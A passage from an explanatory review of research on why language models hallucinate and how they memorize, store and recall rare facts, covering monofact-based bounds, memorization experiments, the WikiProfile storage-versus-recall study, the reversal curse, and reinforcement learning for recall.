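where m is the monofact rate, c measures miscalibration, and r is the ratio of true statements to false ones.

Kalai and Vempala also construct a model that memorizes every statement in its training data and spreads the remaining probability evenly over everything else. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and it hallucinates at a rate of at most m. A model can therefore remember every monofact and still hallucinate at this rate, because the monofacts indicate how many other facts the training data left out.

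*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". It proved that the rate at which a model generates falsehoods is at least about twice its error rate on a yes-or-no test. Half the statements in the test are true and half are random falsehoods, and the model classifies a statement as true if it assigns the statement a probability above a certain threshold. A model with no information gets half the test wrong, so nearly everything it generates is false.

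The older formula gives no useful minimum hallucination rate for birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so r is 1/364, and at 99% confidence the formula's third term is 0.82. The 2025 version replaces that term with 2/364, but its allowance for chance is larger, at (35 + 6 ln n)/√n, where n is the number of statements. It also gives no useful minimum with 1,000 statements, but with 100 million, a monofact rate of 20% gives a minimum hallucination rate of 18%, less any miscalibration.

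### How well the assumptions hold

Many facts are systematic. A model can work out that 17 is less than 252,395 without having read it, and a person's name often suggests a country. Kalai and Vempala exclude such facts from their theory. They also note that the theory does not explain why models invent references to books and articles, a notorious kind of hallucination, because most publications appear in several catalogues and reading lists. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

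Calibration is a reasonable assumption for a base model, which has only been pretrained. If the model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold in the yes-or-no test, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, so pretraining tends to remove the error. Later training may not preserve calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. This evidence is only indirect, because the theorem concerns the probability of a whole fact across all its possible wordings, which Kalai and Vempala acknowledge is intractable to compute for many models.

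A model can also avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would imitate ordinary text poorly, so it would not meet the calibration condition. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. For a released chatbot, the miscalibration term may be large enough to reduce the bound to zero.

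Chatbots still guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute such guessing to the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, and a model with 80% confidence should decline because answering would lose it a point on average. Some models already decline often, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Li's test of obscure facts.

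### Experiments that vary the monofact rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory on data whose monofact rate they controlled. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose too. However, a bigram model can also produce a falsehood by joining halves of two true records, a mechanism the theorem does not depend on.

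They then fine-tuned versions of T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models, on invented biographies with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models hallucinated less when the rate was lower. This supports the theorem less than it seems to, because the number of training examples was fixed. A set with fewer monofacts therefore also had fewer different people and more repeats of each, which would help a model whether or not the theorem was right.

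In another test, Miao and Kearns kept the data's monofact rate at about 28% and deliberately made the model worse calibrated by repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. The smallest T5 model then hallucinated about 40% less, with little change in its accuracy on direct questions. The GPT-2 models hallucinated more when examples were repeated late, but 8–10% less when they were repeated early. The theorem doesn't cover when to repeat examples. Miao and Kearns think repetition makes a model keep to facts it is confident about, but they warn that the model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

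### Discoveries from the same source

Some unseen statements are true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argued that a high monofact rate therefore helps models make discoveries. In the original theory, unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no probability for discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a frontier of promising candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. (Here α is not the exponent of a power law.) If we ignore miscalibration and chance, the share of a model's output that consists of discoveries lies between

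$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,m \quad\text{and}\quad \beta\,m,$$

where ρ is the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With m = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, that is between 1% and 6%. Discoveries come with errors at a fixed rate of exchange. If every candidate on the frontier has an even chance of being true, a model produces one falsehood there for each discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on chemistry and genetics. In the chemistry task, the model had to name a material with given properties. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in its September 2025 copy. In the genetics task, the model had to find the single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity. The researchers raised the monofact rate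 from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and both models made more discoveries at every step in both tasks. On unseen materials from the November 2024 copy, gpt-oss-20b produced more discoveries and more hallucinations as the rate rose.

Variety does not fully explain the result. With the number of examples fixed at 10,000 and the number of chemical systems (sets of elements, such as iron and oxygen) fixed at 5,000, discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. But the rest of the distribution also changed. At a rate of 0%, every system had two examples, while at 40%, 4,000 systems had one example each and 1,000 had six. Training for three or five passes removed the relationship between discoveries and the monofact rate. Calibration error then rose with the monofact rate, as the theory requires, but the model had also seen each one-off example three or five times.

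The word "monofact" has a looser meaning in these experiments than in the theorem. In chemistry it refers to a chemical system that occurs once in the fine-tuning data, although many of these systems will also have appeared in the pretraining data. In genetics it refers to a sequence that does not overlap much with any other. The chemistry prompts also specify the material's elements, whereas the theorem concerns text generated without a prompt. The experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning on many one-off examples helps with new cases of these tasks, but less direct evidence for the formula.

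### Why a learner should remember single examples

Remembering facts seen only once is still worthwhile, even if the minimum hallucination rate comes from facts the model never saw. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) showed that when data is heavy-tailed, a model must memorize examples it saw once to get close to the best possible accuracy. The theorem concerns classification, such as labelling photographs of birds. Feldman counts a label as memorized if including that example in the training data makes the model much more likely to get the label right.

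The data consist of many small groups, such as photos of a particular species taken from below. Some groups that appear once in n examples have a true frequency of around 1/n, so they will probably appear again, and memorizing that one example will help. Others are so rare that they will hardly ever appear again. One example is not enough to distinguish the two kinds, so a learner has to memorize examples of both.

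Feldman works through an example of 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the samples are items that appear only once, and the average true frequency of these items is 0.47/n, about half their observed frequency. A learner that failed to fit any of them would lose about 8 percentage points of accuracy, or 7 if it guessed among ten equally common labels and was right a tenth of the time. The best possible learner would still have an error of about 15%. This agrees with the Good–Turing estimate that 17% of new samples are items the learner has never seen.

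*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to predictions that combine several memorized examples. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), finds it unclear how far such theory applies to typical datasets. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of Feldman's label is a short answer, such as the closing time of a village library, so the theorem gives no reason to memorize the wording of the page where that answer appears.

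### How many copies a passage needs

Most research on memorization in language models measures verbatim recall. Researchers typically give the model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that verbatim memorization grows with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and likewise with the logarithms of model size and prompt length.

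Controlled experiments suggest that a model seldom memorizes a passage verbatim from one copy. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted new passages once into the training of Pythia models. With batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row, and this peak came 25 to 100 steps after the insertion. It reproduced fewer with larger batches, and about 5 when the tokens of a passage were in random order. They also examined the 6% of memorized passages that seemed rarest in Pythia's own training data. All of these fell into four types that could be mistaken for memorization of a single copy. In 54%, the text followed a template and the prompt supplied the variable parts. Another 21% had near-copies that an exact search would miss, 17% continued an obvious pattern such as a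 number sequence, and 8% combined common phrases.

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens that included book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times. They also found that memorization took a substantial number of repeats. With ordinary training, each further copy then added less than the one before. When the model instead had to fill in the middle of passages cut at different points, memorization started more slowly but grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

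How well a model retains a text depends on the spacing of the copies as well as their number. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, inserting the same texts the same number of times, up to 256, in the shorter and longer runs. On nearly every test, models retained less from the same number of copies in the longer run, where the copies were on average five times as far apart. This is nearly a direct test of whether rare items need more exposures as well as more training steps, and it suggests that they do. Part of the difference may come from the longer wait between the last copy and the end of training. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of a run, the final model had not retained them, and when they inserted texts only in the last quarter, it retained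 more than when they spread the copies throughout.

Models do retain some rare passages. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares passages that Pythia models had memorized from five copies or fewer with passages they had memorized from more. For the more repeated passages, updates from other text pushed the model away from the right continuation, so it had to see the passages regularly to retain them. For the rare ones, updates from other text had almost no effect on average. This fits the idea that what a model retains depends on interference as well as the number of exposures. But the comparison included only rare passages that the models had retained, which are the ones most likely to have avoided interference. The models may also have seen these passages more often than the counts show, because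 of near-copies of the kind that Huang and colleagues describe.

Developers can suppress verbatim memorization without removing the text from the training data. The open model *Apertus* (2025) was trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the loss so the model never learns the unbroken sequence. Neither the 8-billion nor the 70-billion-parameter version reproduced inserted book passages, even after 128 exposures.

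### Reproducing a passage and knowing its fact

A model that can recite a sentence stores the fact in that sentence in some form. *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) calls this a low-level representation. This representation may be of little use for answering questions, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with models trained on one biography per person.

Reciting a passage is also much harder than giving a fact. To continue a passage for 50 tokens, a model has to get all 50 right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 95%, it produces the whole passage only 8% of the time. A short answer may depend on one or two tokens, so an exposure can make a fact much more likely without making the passage reproducible. In Wei and colleagues' larger model, the loss on Wikipedia passages was measurably lower after four copies, but exact reproduction appeared only at 16.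 A single copy of a PopQA question with its answer raised accuracy on such questions, although the test repeated the wording the model had seen.

Their invented biographies separate the two abilities more clearly. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could fill in a missing detail almost every time if the prompt included all the text before it. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. Replacing the identical copies with paraphrases improved name-only accuracy when the biography appeared many times. Accuracy also varied by kind of detail, such as occupation or email address, so the model could reproduce one fact from a biography but not the next.

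## Facts that are stored but not recalled

As the experiments with invented biographies showed, a model may have learned a fact even if it answers wrongly. A fact is encoded if the model's parameters hold it, and recalled if the model produces it when asked. Most studies of rare facts have measured only recall.

### Separate tests for storage and recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately. They could not inspect the parameters of commercial models, so they defined both by the models' output. They counted a fact as encoded if the model can complete it in the passage where it originally appeared, and as known if the model can answer questions about it without the passage.

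Their test, WikiProfile, uses the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, which developers very often include in training data. From 10,000 pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out names, dates and other details that the preceding text determines but does not make easy to guess. It then wrote questions about each detail and used Google Search to check that each question had only one answer. If any question failed, the researchers dropped the fact. They also reviewed 237 suspicious facts by hand and removed 43, which left 2,150.

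One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

| Test | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The passage, cut off just before Paterson's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same passage, ending in a question | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question | Only a question about the band's bassist | Bobby Paterson |
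| Reverse question | Only a question about the band Paterson formed | Love and Money |

The direct and reverse questions each come in two wordings, and all four also have multiple-choice versions. Each model answered every question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the first two tests, and as known if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. The models took the first two tests without thinking, meaning without writing out any reasoning first, because reasoning might let them work out a fact they had not stored. They answered the other questions both with and without thinking.

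Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models: four Gemini models, five GPT models and four sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows what share of all facts fell into each group for seven of these models.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
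| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The strongest models encoded nearly every fact but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Among the Gemma models, greater size mainly increased the number of facts encoded. The share of facts that the model failed to encode fell from 85% in the smallest to 23% in the largest, but the share that was encoded and never recalled rose from 13% to 32%.

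Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two are defined. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers four questions correctly, two direct and two reverse. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and all four questions for about 65%. If the reverse questions were ignored, its recall failures when answering without thinking would fall by about half.

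### Rare facts and weak traces

Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to compare common and rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones.

Multiplying these rates gives direct recall of about 84% for all popular facts and 60% for all rare ones. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, direct recall of rare facts would rise only to 63%. Storage therefore explains about 3 points of the 24-point gap, and recall explains the rest. In smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B, storage explains much more of the gap.

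A passage of about 100 words is a much stronger cue than a short question, so a weakly learned fact might pass the first test and fail the second even if storage and recall are not separate processes. The OLMo experiment with invented facts suggested that a rare fact may be hard to recall simply because the model has seen it too few times for the right answer to become the most likely one. In that case, more exposures would help, as would better methods of recall.

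A fact may also be stored in a form that suits one task but not another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li's models tied facts to the preceding text instead of the person's name. Such a fact counts as encoded under the WikiProfile definition, but the model never learned the link needed to answer the question, so calling this a failure to find a stored fact is a little misleading.

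### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not recall directly. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that the model had not encoded. The gain was largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

Thinking made these models right more consistently across their eight answers, so more varied guesses do not explain the improvement. By contrast, when the Gemma models, which have no such training, were prompted to reason step by step, they became more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right nearly every time.

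In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. When they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from extra computation, whatever the words are. Most of the rest seems to come from recalling related facts. The researchers listed the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the list with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit, perhaps because the related facts recreate part of the context in which the model learned the answer. However, a model that invented facts while reasoning was more likely to answer wrongly.

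### Questions in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned models on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a prompt gave only the description, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

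The reversal curse matters for rare facts because a fact that appears only once or twice may appear in only one direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that Zipf's law makes the problem persist even with trillions of training tokens. When they trained models on both ordinary text and a reversed copy that kept names intact, the models did much better at recalling facts in the opposite direction.

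Calderon and colleagues think the problem lies in recall. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. But on multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models, and it was easier for nine of them. The researchers conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions.

The multiple-choice result doesn't establish that, because a model given Love and Money as an option can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, which needs only the forward association. Other evidence suggests that the reverse link can be missing altogether. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that on one reversed task, GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% while Llama scored 0%. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its accuracy by about 70 points.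 Facts about the fictitious celebrities appeared in only one direction, whereas other web pages may well state a Wikipedia fact in both. So the reversal curse may be a failure of learning for the rarest facts and mostly a failure of recall for better-known ones.

### Answers that a model ranks highly but never gives

In an earlier paper, *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for stored facts in models' internal activity. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state and estimates whether an answer is correct. To score a model on a question, they paired each right answer with each wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer ranked higher.

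One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Pairing each of the two right candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's output probabilities ranked three of them correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

Across all the questions, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best measure based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave the correct answer in 1,000 samples.

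Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. A model that associates a singer with country music could favour a country music label without having stored which label released the singer's records. The probe shows that the model has useful information about the answer, but the model may not have stored the fact itself.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. But the first token is also a hint, since a model with no stored information about the 1900 Olympics might still turn "P" into "Paris". In four of the models, they therefore compared the right first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. The models continued more confidently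 after the right token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is evidence of stored information, but the modest difference suggests that the hint itself accounts for many of the corrected errors.

### Knowledge or luck in repeated samples

Repeated sampling has a similar problem. Suppose a model has stored only that someone was born in a large Italian city, and picks one of 50 such cities at random each time it is asked. Each answer has a 2% chance of being right, but the chance of at least one right answer in 256 tries is 99%. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first for 17.2% of questions from DBpedia and in its top five for 57.9%. Some of that difference could be due to chance on questions with few plausible answers.

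This kind of luck affects WikiProfile much less, because a model needs at least five right answers out of eight gradable ones. A model guessing among 50 cities would almost never do that. Small samples can also cause the opposite error. An answer with a 1% probability fails to appear in 128 samples more than a quarter of the time, so its absence doesn't show that the model hasn't stored it.

### Training a model to recall

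In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to try to make stored facts easier to recall. For each training question, the model gave five short answers without reasoning, and a second model marked them right or wrong. Training then made the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all five answers were wrong, the question gave no useful training signal.

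To make sure they were not simply teaching the model the answers, the researchers searched for similar training and test questions, had a language model judge whether each pair concerned the same fact, and removed the test question if it did. They also compared the method with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the correct answers. The table gives average accuracy for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

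| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9% | 57.3% | 65.2% |
| Natural Questions | 24.8% | 26.2% | 39.1% |
| PopQA | 20.5% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| SimpleQA | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

Reinforcement learning produced an average relative gain of 27%. Most of the newly correct answers were ones the models had occasionally given before training. Among questions a model first got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those it had answered correctly in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier samples, but only 6–13% of those it had never answered correctly in those samples. The trained models' advantage over the originals also shrank as the number of samples rose to 256.

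The most useful training questions were those the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on all the data. The model attempted each question 40 times over eight passes of training. If the probability of a right answer is 1 in 500 per attempt, one will turn up at least once for about 8% of such questions, and training can then reinforce it.

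The controls make it unlikely that the training taught the tested facts, but it could still have improved the models' guesses by teaching them which kinds of answer are usually right. This concern is greatest for PopQA, whose questions cover only 16 kinds of relationship. PopQA is also the test closest to rare facts, yet it provides the weakest evidence for a special effect on recall, because supervised fine-tuning achieved most of the gain there. Neither method helped on SimpleQA, where the models were almost never right to begin with.

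*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also improve the reasoning a model writes before it answers a factual question. The right reasoning is whatever helps the model recall the fact, even if it isn't a logical argument.

### Clues in the passage, and facts beyond English Wikipedia

The most obvious objection to WikiProfile is that a model could guess the missing detail from the passage. A paragraph about a Bavarian village, for example, might narrow down its district. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can rarely guess the answers this way, but a stronger one is better at using clues. Facts that became public only after a model's training ended would be a good control.

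However, clues cannot easily explain most of the gap for rare facts. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro's recall of the rare facts it had encoded rose from 63% to 83%, and it answered those questions without seeing the passage. The model must have stored most of these facts in some form, or at least enough related information to work them out.

It is far less certain that the result applies to much rarer facts. Even the least viewed pages in WikiProfile are encyclopedia articles, and their facts come from the opening sections, which other sites often copy. A fact like the closing time of a village library would be unlikely to appear in such a test. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold outside Wikipedia.

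In November 2026, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues reported very different results for 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They asked five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, about each fact in Arabic and English. They counted a fact as unknown if at most one of a model's eight answers was right. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown, and even among the most popular tenth the share was at least 58%. These figures are somewhat too high because the automatic grading rejected some right answers.

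Aijaz and colleagues argue that the models mostly lack these facts, since eight attempts produced no right answer for 91–98% of the unknown facts. This is weak evidence, because the probe in *Inside-Out* favoured some correct answers that 1,000 samples had missed. The effect of thinking is more informative. It raised the share of Arabic facts classed as known for Gemma 4 12B from 6.5% to 9.0%, a net gain of less than 3% of the previously unknown facts. If the model had stored most of the others, thinking would probably have recovered more. A completion test using the original Arabic passages would help settle the question.

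### Rereading studies of direct answers

Studies that score only direct answers set a lower limit on what a model has stored. This matters most for the strongest models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did far better on Li's hard questions when it reasoned first. For the older and weaker models that Kandpal and colleagues tested, facts the model never stored probably explain a much larger share of the errors, as they do for the smaller Gemma models.

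Models still answer questions about rare facts less accurately, because rare facts are at a disadvantage in both storage and recall. But the frequency at which a model starts to answer questions about a fact may be well above the frequency at which it starts to store it. Accuracy curves alone therefore cannot show how many exposures storage takes. The WikiProfile results cannot show this either, because page views do not measure exposures.
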